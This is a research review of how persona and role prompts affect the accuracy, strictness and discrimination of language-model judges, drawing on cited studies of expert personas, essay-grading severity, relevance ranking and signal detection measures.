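# Effects of persona and role prompts on the judgments of language-model evaluators

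## Judge models, role prompts and the difference between accuracy and strictness

A judge model is a large language model used to score or give a verdict on an answer, a text or an action. Researchers and companies use judge models, a practice usually called LLM-as-a-judge, because human graders are slow and expensive and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count overlapping words, are poor measures of the quality of an essay or a conversation. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that a strong model could match human levels of agreement when rating chatbot answers, and other researchers soon extended the method to summaries, translations and many other tasks. However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that relied on a judge model explicitly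 validated it against human judgment.

Many judge prompts begin by assigning the model a role, such as expert, strict reviewer or referee. The role might affect how often the judge is right, how harsh it is, or how it scores morally significant actions, and each of these can change without the others.

### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge's output usually takes one of three forms. A binary verdict is a yes or a no. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, for example, gave their judges a hard exam question, a model's answer and the verified answer, and asked whether the model had got it right. A graded score places the item on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for a news summary or 0 to 1000 for a school essay. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two items.

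*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints one template for a score from 1 to 10 and another for a choice between two responses, and both open with "You are an expert evaluator." The pairwise prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which has the judge rate each of two answers from 1 to 9, opens with another stock phrase, "act as an impartial judge". A role is optional, and one sample prompt in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) is just a yes-or-no question about whether an article supports a sentence.

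A prompt from *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) is a complete example. The task is to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request was harmful.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role line | "You are a senior AI safety evaluator with extensive experience in content moderation" |
| Context | The user's request and the chatbot's reply |
| Criteria | Harmful: specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour. Not harmful: a refusal, a redirection, or general information only |
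| Output format | A structured record with a verdict (harmful or not harmful) and a rationale |

The no-role baseline is the same prompt with only the role line removed. Zhang's baseline begins "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric." Any claim about a role's effect is a comparison between the prompts with and without that line.

Clean baselines are uncommon. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) build their prompts from interchangeable blocks (role, criteria, rubric, output format) and compare a strict judge with a plain one. But their plain judge of news summaries is already described as "a strict and consistent evaluator", as they point out. Role lines also tend to come with extra instructions. The strict essay judge in the same experiments must assume that the essay has flaws, and may not score a criterion above 3 out of 5 without specific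 evidence. This scoring rule would probably lower scores whatever role the judge was given. Even a rewording that leaves the request unchanged can shift scores, an effect called wording noise.

### Kinds of role

The roles in these studies fall into five rough kinds, and people expect different things from each.

An expert role prompt describes the model as competent. Typical examples are Zhang's "senior AI safety evaluator" and the "expert evaluator" in the stock templates. People who write such prompts presumably hope for better judgment, since the wording gives little indication of whether to be strict or lenient.

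A disposition role describes a temperament. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, a test of small open models as judges, wrote six role prompts. One turns the judge into "a highly critical academic reviewer" who should lower the score when uncertain, and another into "a supportive teacher" who gives partial credit. Here the direction of the push is explicit. (The kinds overlap, of course: an academic reviewer is also an expert, and a teacher has an occupation.)

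Occupation roles give the model only the name of a job or social position. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) used roles including "mother", "judge", "principal" and "community leader". Each role is a critic that accepts or rejects a draft answer. A critic that rejects the draft also sends feedback to the model that wrote it, and the process repeats until every critic accepts or the system reaches its round limit. The prompts are deliberately bare and differ from one another by only one to three words. They are among the purest role prompts in the literature because they contain no paragraph of scoring advice that could also affect the verdict.

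An identity role gives the judge a demographic profile or a political ideology. The aim is often to reproduce the verdicts of a particular group, so the right answer depends on the role. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) investigates whether a profile moves the judge's labels closer to those that real members of the group gave. It may move them further away if it evokes a stereotype.

Fictional characters seem to be rare as judges. *RoleCDE* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas for role-playing models, has the model choose between two options while playing a described person whose core value conflicts with traditional ones. The judge that then sorts the choice into one of four classes is again "an expert evaluator", not a character. A game master, who runs a role-playing game and rules on what the players' actions lead to, falls between an occupation and a fictional role.

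The prompt gives all of these roles to the judge. The person asking can also have a role, which is easy to confuse with the judge's. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) scripted conversations in which the user first came across as one of twenty professionals, from physician to payday lender, and then asked how wrong an act such as cheating or breaking the law seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings varied with the user's profession, even though the model was given no role and the user never took a moral position.

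A model may adapt to its audience without adopting a role of its own, so "role effects" in general should be interpreted with some care. Fourie and colleagues also could not include a no-role baseline, because in pilot runs even a generic introduction led the models to attribute some profession to the user.

### Accuracy, strictness and discrimination

Accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match a reference, such as a known answer or human labels. Strictness is how good an item must be for the judge to pass it; a stricter judge gives the same items lower scores. Discrimination is how well the judge's scores separate good items from bad ones, regardless of the pass mark. A single accuracy figure combines the effects of strictness and discrimination.

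Suppose a judge scores each item for quality and passes it if the score is above a pass mark. Half of the items are good. Good items score 2 on average and bad items score 0, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With a pass mark of 1, halfway between the two averages, the judge passes 84% of the good items and 16% of the bad ones, so 84% of its verdicts are right.

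If the mark is raised to 1.5, the judge passes 69% of the good items and 7% of the bad ones, and accuracy falls to 81%. The judge has only become stricter. It still separates the good items from the bad exactly as well as before, because neither curve has moved.

Someone who saw only the fall from 84% to 81% could not know this. A more lenient judge would produce the same figure, and so would a judge that really had become worse at telling the items apart:

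| Invented judge | Good items passed | Bad items passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark 1 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Stricter: pass mark 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 81% |
| More lenient: pass mark 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 81% |
| Worse discrimination: good items average only 1.76, pass mark 0.88 | 81% | 19% | 81% |

Greater strictness alone can raise accuracy. If only one item in ten is good, raising the pass mark from 1 to 1.5 increases accuracy from 84% to 91%, because the judge fails more items of every kind and most items deserve to fail. A role prompt that only made the judge stricter would then seem to have made it better at telling good items from bad.

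Signal detection theory, a framework for describing observers who must decide whether a signal is present, puts numbers on the two quantities. Write H for the share of good items that the judge passes and F for the share of bad items that it passes. Let z convert a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For curves of equal width, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, gives these formulas:

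d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination and c, the criterion, measures strictness. At a pass mark of 1, the invented judge has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. Raising the mark to 1.5 leaves d′ at 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 and raises c by 0.5, the same amount as the mark. The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to models that audit another model's recommendations. It counts the rejection of a flawed item as a hit, so a more negative c in that paper means a stricter judge.

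Real judges can also become stricter with little change in their ability to tell better essays from weaker ones. Song and colleagues had six models grade 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, with the plain prompt and with the strict one. The strict prompt lowered the average score from 3.345 to 2.733, further below the human average of 3.486. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical distance from the human scores, rose from 0.644 to 0.973. But the correlation between the judges' ranking of the essays and the human ranking barely changed, from 0.504 to 0.499.

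Models also differ in strictness before anyone gives them different roles. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve judge models score 977 Portuguese-language essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity spanned 219 points. A student near a cut-off could pass or fail depending on which model graded the essay, and no one could detect this from the correlations alone.

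For yes-or-no verdicts, Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes. Across their sixty combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy averaged 96.5% and design choices rarely changed it much, but detailed prompts cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on their 600 items, so that cut amounts to roughly six verdicts. On the 553 items where at least 90% of the combinations agreed, they took the majority verdict as the correct answer, so the reference depends partly on the judges being tested. Their result is good evidence that the kind of error a judge makes can change while its accuracy stays about the same, but weaker evidence about how many verdicts change in practice.

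Strictness can also shift while the role prompt stays fixed. Chen and colleagues told all five of their judges to act as an independent quality-control reviewer, then varied how thoroughly the recommending model claimed to have checked its work. As those claims grew more detailed, the most susceptible judge's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Detection of planted errors stayed above 99% across the five judges. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion, which seems right but incomplete. A judge that rejects nearly all flawed work and 96% of correct work barely distinguishes the two, and with detection so close to its ceiling, it is hard to say how much discrimination remained.

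A role that only makes the judge stricter will affect binary verdicts and graded scores, but it should leave most pairwise choices unchanged. A pairwise comparison has no pass mark, and a uniformly harsh judge rates both items lower but still picks the same winner.

### A stolen lamp

Moral verdicts are harder because there is often no answer key. For example, an agent (a language model that chooses its own actions) might be playing a text adventure (a game controlled by typed commands) and reach a cellar too dark to enter. It steals a lamp from a neighbour's kitchen, goes down and solves the puzzle. A judge model then has to rate how wrong the theft was on a scale from 0 to 10, and its score may later serve as a reward in the agent's training.

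Suppose a judge model gives a score of 6 to the theft of a neighbour's lamp in a game when it has no role, and 2 when the prompt opens with "you are a game master". Calling either score accurate would require a reference score, and reasonable people would disagree about what that should be. The puzzle requires the lamp and no real neighbour has lost anything, but taking it was still stealing, and the judge's criteria may or may not make an exception for games.

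There are three views of what the role line does in a case like this, and each can be right about some roles and wrong about others. The first is that a role adds no competence, so a model told "you are an expert referee" gives verdicts that match a reference no more often than before. The second is that a role changes how strict the model is, so the game master would judge the theft of the lamp and everything else the agent does more leniently, but rank the acts much as before. The third, which Zhou and colleagues argue is true of the roles "mother" and "judge", is that a role brings values with it, so the game master might accept the theft and still condemn a killing.

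## The view that a role does not make a model more accurate

On this view, a role may change the tone or length of a model's verdict, but it shouldn't make the verdict right more often. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training sets before anyone writes a prompt. The line "you are an expert referee" doesn't add any rules of the sport to them. If a verdict depends on whether a player was offside, the role doesn't change whether the model can apply the offside rule.

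One reply is that a role might draw out information that a model has learned but does not use. Its training text came from professors and also from people who were guessing, and a role might steer its answers towards what the professors wrote. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, gives roughly this rationale for role prompts, which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all recommend in their guides.

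The disagreement is mostly about how well a model performs without a role. If it already gives its best answer by default, an expert role can't improve that answer. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) treat it as ideal for a model to be competent without being told to act as an expert. Developers train chat models to answer correctly for ordinary users, who mostly don't assign roles, so it would be a little surprising if an expert role made them much more accurate.

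The view also implies that expert roles should leave accuracy roughly unchanged and ignorant ones should lower it, because a role can't add knowledge but can easily lead a model to withhold some.

### Exam questions

Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than models that judge. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) reported one of the large early tests in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. (Mingqian Zheng is not the Zheng who led the 2023 work on rating chatbot answers.) They gave open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families 2,410 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested each question without a role and then with each of 162 roles placed before it. Of these, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend.

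None of the 162 roles significantly improved accuracy over asking the question without a role. Most made no significant difference, and a few lowered accuracy, such as "ecologist" on the Mistral model. No role had a measurable effect on two of the Qwen models. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after the fact, accuracy rose significantly, but chance alone would produce a rise like this. Ten independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, and here there were 162 roles to pick from. To use this effect in practice, someone would have to choose the role in advance, and their automatic selection methods often did no better than picking at random.

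Those models are old now, and the questions were not especially hard. Basil and colleagues used six later models from OpenAI and Google and two harder tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%. The other test was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question. They compared a baseline prompt with eight "world-class" expert roles in different fields and three roles with little knowledge (a layperson, a young child and a toddler). Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

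On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model. The only significant gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 9.8 percentage points higher in the role of "a young child who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up". That role implies no expertise that could explain the gain. A few odd results are expected with this many comparisons, and Basil and colleagues treat this one as a quirk of the model.

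On the MMLU-Pro questions, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved under all five expert roles reported for that test, including by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. Engineering knowledge probably doesn't explain that gain, because the other roles also helped and the score includes law and chemistry questions. Perhaps the model just responds well to a confident opening sentence.

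The results for the ignorant roles were closer to what the view predicts. All three lowered the accuracy of o4-mini on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler, who "thinks the moon is made of cheese", significantly lowered GPT-4o's. When given the role of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually citing a lack of relevant expertise. The role did not change the model's knowledge but led it to withhold answers. A judge model assigned a narrow specialism might refuse in the same way.

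The Wharton design has two weaknesses. Its standard system prompt already describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so the baseline apparently included a role. The confidence intervals on the significant gains also extend about six points either side, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of one or two points from an expert role.

### When the expert does worse

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) go further in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, claiming that expert roles reduce accuracy on knowledge questions. The paper is also known as PRISM, after the training method it proposes. In its main comparison, the model scored 71.6% on MMLU without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal persona of about five tokens (such as "You are a mathematician"), and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens.

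They also matched each subject area to a suitable persona and compared five small models with and without the persona. The table shows MMLU accuracy and the average score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions whose answers a judge model scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched persona | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
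| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

MMLU accuracy fell in all five. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into a mode of following instructions, at the expense of recalling facts. That may be part of the cause, but lost recall doesn't seem to explain the biggest drop. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The persona in that case was a general one, a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", and with the same persona the model scored 68.0% on the miscellaneous subjects.

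The scoring method may be responsible for these results. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the highest as the answer, without having the models write anything. A long prefix that disrupted the choice of letter would lower the score even if the model's knowledge of economics were unchanged. The results are therefore good evidence that a persona can disrupt a forced choice, but weaker evidence that an expert role reduces a model's knowledge.

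An accidental disturbance of this kind would also explain why details irrelevant to the task affect accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Besides expert personas, they tried personas that gave only a name ("Your name is Gustavo") or a favourite colour. The worst of the names or colours significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the typical harm, but they also found a significant average loss in a regression over all the personas.

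If a favourite colour can do this, a change of a few points under an expert role doesn't say much about expertise.

### Results in favour of expert roles

*Principled Personas* also contains some of the more careful evidence that expert roles can improve accuracy. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on at least 78% of tasks for every model. Generic expert roles ("You are an expert in math") had a small, non-significant positive effect on average. The gains became significant when another model, Gemma-2-27B, first read each question and wrote a specialist role to fit it, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation. Each step towards greater specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points.

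Such a tailored line tells the model what the question is about. A hint from a model with 27 billion parameters could help one with 2 or 3 billion, but that can't be the whole explanation, because larger models benefited more. Llama-3.1-70B improved significantly on 37% of the tasks with moderately specialised experts and got significantly worse on none. The claim that a role can never improve an answer is therefore too strong. A custom-made expert line gives a small gain, although a stock one gives no reliable gain.

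Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains, of up to 44 percentage points, in the more recent *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step and tested the combination on 20 models and seven benchmarks.

The 44-point gain comes from Gemma 3 12B on a set of algebra problems with five options. The model scored 23.23% with the plain step-by-step prompt, little better than guessing, and 67.32% with the role. But with no role, the same model solved about 86% of a set of grade-school word problems, so it could evidently do arithmetic. Khan and colleagues extracted answers with a program that looks for the first token in a valid form, such as a capital letter from A to E, and the program was probably misreading the model's answers to the plain prompt.

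Other results of theirs show equally large drops. On a set of common-sense questions, Phi-4 scored 73.20% with the plain prompt and 40.00% with the role. The stronger models' gains are more believable. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 72.44% to 80.31% on the algebra problems. But the researchers had chosen the role by trying all eight candidates on the smaller GPT-4o-mini and keeping the best one for each task, and the role prompt also worded the step-by-step instruction differently from the baseline. On the grade-school problems, where GPT-4o already scored about 89%, the role had no effect.

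### Answers without a key

Expert roles help more when the answer is a piece of writing. In the main MT-Bench comparison by Hu and colleagues, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including information extraction (by 0.65 points) and science questions (by 0.60). They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities and mathematics. Without a role, one model correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. In the role of a mathematician, it counted 3 + 6 = 9 outcomes below 3, and its score fell from 9 to 1.5.

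Each category has only ten questions, so a few answers like that can change an average a lot. The scores also come from a judge model, which has its own biases. Hu and colleagues write that the science persona, whose answers scored higher, adds no facts but produces a structured format closer to what the judge expects.

In a similar case, their "safety monitor" persona raised the share of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. This change in behaviour is useful, but it isn't evidence of better judgment, because a model that refused every request would score 100% on the same measure.

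In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the qualities that an overall mark combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt produced them. The table compares three of the four conditions. In the third, the system searched the collection of roles for candidates, and a language model chose the most suitable one.

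| Quality | No role | Generic expert | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

Adding a role barely changed accuracy, but it increased depth and reduced clarity. The answers with roles had more technical terms and more caveats, which seem to suit people asking for advice. On questions such as whether to worry about chest pain, answers with the chosen role averaged 4.403, compared with 4.376 for answers with no role. On requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, answers with no role averaged 4.435, compared with 4.319 for the chosen role.

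The scores in the accuracy column come from one judge model and were not checked against verified answers, so they are weaker evidence than the exam results. The depth column is perhaps more useful to anyone who uses judge models. An expert role makes an answer sound more expert, and a judge model scores it higher for that.

### From answering to judging

Picking an option on an exam resembles judging because the model only has to recognise the right candidate, not produce one. The mechanics can also be nearly identical. Hu and colleagues read off the probabilities of four letters, and some judges of search results read off the probability of "Yes". If a role line can't help a model recognise the right answer to a chemistry question, it is hard to see how it would help the same model recognise that a student's answer to that question is right.

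The analogy also fails for many judges because the prompt supplies most of the knowledge they need. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges saw the verified answer beside the model's answer and mainly had to compare the two. Lack of knowledge does not limit their accuracy in that task, so evidence about knowledge has little bearing on it.

An exam question, like a pairwise comparison, has no pass mark. A role that made a judge stricter could change its accuracy on single items, as in the invented example with one good item in ten, but exam results would not show this, however many questions the exam included.

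Unlike answers to factual questions, such as the boiling point of water at sea level, the right verdict in an evaluation is sometimes a convention. Whether a web page is "relevant", or a summary deserves a 4 for coherence, depends on the standard that a particular group of human raters applied. Naming that group in the role could give the judge information about which standard to use, so the argument that a role line supplies no knowledge doesn't cover these cases.

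Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, tested a role prompt at Microsoft. Their judge, a version of GPT-4, rated how relevant a document was to a search query. Half of the prompts opened with "You are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages". The researchers chose the phrase because Google uses "search quality rater" in its published guidelines for human raters, and they hoped it would serve as shorthand for those guidelines, which run to more than 170 pages.

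Adding a role to the prompt did not make the judge more accurate. On 3,000 pairs of queries and documents with expert human labels, the basic prompt reached a Cohen's κ of 0.38 (κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). With the role as the only addition, κ fell to 0.32. The chance that the judge put two documents in the same order as the humans did also fell, from 0.73 to 0.71, so the role did more than shift the pass mark. Across all the prompt variants, the role lowered κ by 0.04 on average. Asking the judge to rate the topic and trustworthiness of a page separately before giving an overall score raised κ by 0.21.

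One possible reason is that the human labels did not come from Google's raters. They came from assessors at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, so the role may have pointed to the wrong standard. Thomas and colleagues also found that simple paraphrases of the prompt changed performance unpredictably, and a fall of 0.04 or 0.06 could be wording noise. Their experiment is better evidence that the role brought no benefit than that it did damage. Still, it is a direct comparison on a judge, with human labels and a baseline without the role line, and there are few of those. (Laddha and colleagues' *SLMJury* also has a condition with no system prompt.)

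### A fragile way of scoring

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested personas as a minor part of their study. They had ChatGPT rate 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and measured how well its ratings correlated with human ones. They compared a method called G-Eval, in which the judge outputs only a number, with two methods in which it also explains its rating. They then added one of two openings to the prompt. In the first, they told the judge to assume that it was "a professional and careful human evaluator" recruited and paid for the task. In the second, they described a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant.

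With the score-only method, the human-evaluator opening reduced the correlation for coherence from 0.450 to 0.308 and for consistency from 0.370 to 0.248. The correlations for fluency and relevance fell less, and the AI-assistant opening had similar effects. When the judge analysed the summary before rating it, the correlation for coherence fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. Under both openings, the methods that asked for an explanation still had higher correlations than the score-only method.

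Uniform strictness can't explain these drops, but they may be due more to the scoring method than to the roles. Even without a persona, lowering the temperature (which controls how random the output is) from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the score-only correlation for coherence from 0.450 to 0.356. The persona runs also averaged 5 ratings per summary, while the original runs averaged 20, which may explain a little of the drop.

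The tables also give the same figures, to three decimal places on all four qualities, for rating first and explaining afterwards under the human-evaluator opening and for the temperature experiment at 0.7, so one set is probably a copying error. The figures for analysing first are safer to rely on. In those too, explaining the rating improved agreement with people, but telling the judge that it was a careful professional did not.

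### Search ranking

The best evidence against the view comes from models that rank search results. *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (2024) compared many prompt variations, including prompts with and without a role. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) report in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* that the role in that work, "RankGPT", improved the results. They wanted to know how much depended on the role's exact wording.

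The researchers built a one-sentence template that introduces the model as a search assistant and says it "can", "will" or "shall" rank passages by relevance to a query. One adjective describes the assistant and one adverb describes how it ranks. Combining ten favourable adjectives such as "expert" and "reliable", ten favourable adverbs such as "carefully", and the three modal verbs gives 300 positive roles. Another 300 roles are negative, with words such as "clumsy" and "wrongly". Llama-3.1-8B ranked passages under each of the 600 roles. The researchers scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

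When the model judged one passage at a time, every positive role beat the no-role baseline and every negative role fell below it. This pattern held across hundreds of wordings, so it is unlikely to be luck. Uniform strictness can't explain it either, because judging every passage equally harshly would leave the ranking unchanged. The positive roles seem to have made the model better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones, which contradicts the view that a role does not improve accuracy.

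The pattern was less consistent when the model compared passages in pairs. Most positive roles still beat the baseline, but some did worse, and some negative roles beat it. If a role description works by setting the level of competence, a search assistant that ranks passages "terribly" should not outperform one with no description. Scores for the negative roles also ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 on one dataset, although all of them described a bad assistant. That spread suggests that the model was reacting to particular words as much as to the idea of a good or bad searcher.

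The template also does more than assign a role. "Wrongly" comes close to telling the model to answer incorrectly, so the low scores partly reflect the model following instructions. "Carefully" is an instruction about how to do the task, and the same sentence mentions relevance to the query, which the prompt asks about again later. Wang and colleagues, who analyzed the model's internal activity, attribute more of the effect to the adverb than to the adjective. Moving "carefully" from the role line to the task instructions would be an easy way to test whether the gain depends on the role. If the gain remained, ranking would no longer be an exception to the view, but if it disappeared, a role would have made at least one small model a more accurate judge.

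## The view that a role makes a judge stricter or more lenient

A role can change a judge's verdicts without adding to what the model knows. On this view, roles mainly move the pass mark. A model playing a harsh reviewer fails borderline answers that it would otherwise pass, and a model playing a kind teacher does the opposite. Both rank the answers in roughly the same order as a judge with no role.

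This view is compatible with the belief that roles add no competence. Moving the pass mark can raise or lower accuracy, so a strict role should help a judge that passes too many answers and hurt one that already fails too many. A judge should also fail more good answers under a strict role and pass more bad ones under a lenient role.

### How to measure strictness

The simplest method is to have a judge score items that people have already scored and subtract the human average from the judge's. Researchers in educational testing call this difference the rater's severity. Sunkavalli compared the twelve essay judges this way. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored out of 1000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. On four sets of English essays with two trained human graders each, the two graders' averages differed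 by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

A strict role can apparently lower scores about as much as a change of model version. In the Korean essay experiment by Song and colleagues, the strict prompt lowered the average score by 0.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 15% of the range. Sunkavalli did not vary the role, but found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, or 13% of the range.

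Researchers can measure how far a role shifts a judge's average score without human scores, which they need only to determine whether the shift is an improvement.

Raw averages can mislead near the ends of a scale, where a judge has no room to go higher or lower. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, deals with this by working in log-odds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses it for human and model ratings of summaries, in this form:

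log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ reflects how hard it is to score well on a criterion such as fluency, and τ is the threshold between the scores c and c + 1. The model subtracts the same severity from every item, so it describes a judge for whom only the pass mark has changed.

Suppose δ and τ are 0, and a rater has to give either a 4 or a 5 to each of two summaries, whose qualities are 1 and 3. A rater with severity 0 gives them a 5 with probabilities of 73% and 95%. If severity rises to 1, the probabilities fall to 50% and 88%. The gap between the two summaries grows from 22 to 38 percentage points, although the rater is no better at telling them apart. The gap was smaller at severity 0 because the rater gave both summaries a 5 most of the time, which left less room for a difference.

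In *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the same model to hate speech, a "severe" rater is one who is less likely to label a comment hateful. The paper treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, not as a reason to adjust the model. By the same reasoning, if a role changes which items score well, a single severity number won't describe its effect.

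### Six roles and 64,824 answers

Laddha and colleagues tested the effect of roles in June 2026. Two student models, one strong and one weaker, each answered 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, which gave 64,824 answers. A judge saw the question, the known answer and the student's answer, and decided whether the student was correct. A program checked each verdict by comparing the student's final answer with the known one.

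Five small judges evaluated all the answers with no role and with each of six roles. Besides the strict academic reviewer and the supportive teacher, the roles were an industry professional who values usefulness, an evaluator who looks only at logic, a safety auditor who looks for unsupported claims, and an evaluator of helpfulness. The researchers ran everything twice, once with short verdicts of up to 10 tokens, enough for one word, and once with long verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the judge could reason first.

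| Judge | Verdict | No role | Strict reviewer | Lenient teacher | Best role minus worst role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% | 10.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% | 6.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | Long | 87.81% | 87.71% | 87.79% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | Short | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% | 0.08 |
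| Qwen3-14B | Long | 87.93% | 87.75% | 88.01% | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | Short | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | Long | 87.17% | 87.26% | 85.90% | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | Short | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% | 1.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | Long | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% | 11.74 |

Most roles did very little. For Qwen3-14B with short verdicts, the best and worst roles differed by 0.08 percentage points, or about 50 verdicts out of 64,824. The two large drops came from the roles with an explicit direction. The lenient teacher took Llama-3.1-8B from 86.79% to 76.59%, and the strict reviewer took Phi-4-mini from 87.61% to 75.70% when it reasoned at length. (Both role prompts also contain grading instructions, so the role itself may not deserve all the credit or blame.)

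Laddha and colleagues conclude that the better judges have a stable sense of what counts as correct, which a change of framing can't alter. That may be true, but a judge's pass mark also makes little difference on this task, because the prompt supplies the known answer and tells the judge to look only at the final answer. If the correct answer is 42 and the student wrote 41, the case isn't borderline, and a strict judge and a lenient one should agree. I would not expect the same stability when a judge has to decide whether an essay is good enough.

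The checking program may also account for some of the remaining errors. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the best judges all score between 79% and 80%, regardless of model family or verdict length. Such similar scores would be surprising if the judges themselves were making the mistakes.

Longer reasoning widened the differences between roles for three of the five judges, most of all for Phi-4-mini, where the gap between the best and worst roles grew from 1.06 to 11.74 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that every extra token of reasoning gives the role another chance to influence the argument. A judge told to be strict can reason its way out of a correct verdict over thousands of tokens, but has no room to do so in a one-word answer. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, however, longer reasoning narrowed the gap, so it doesn't always make a judge more susceptible to its role.

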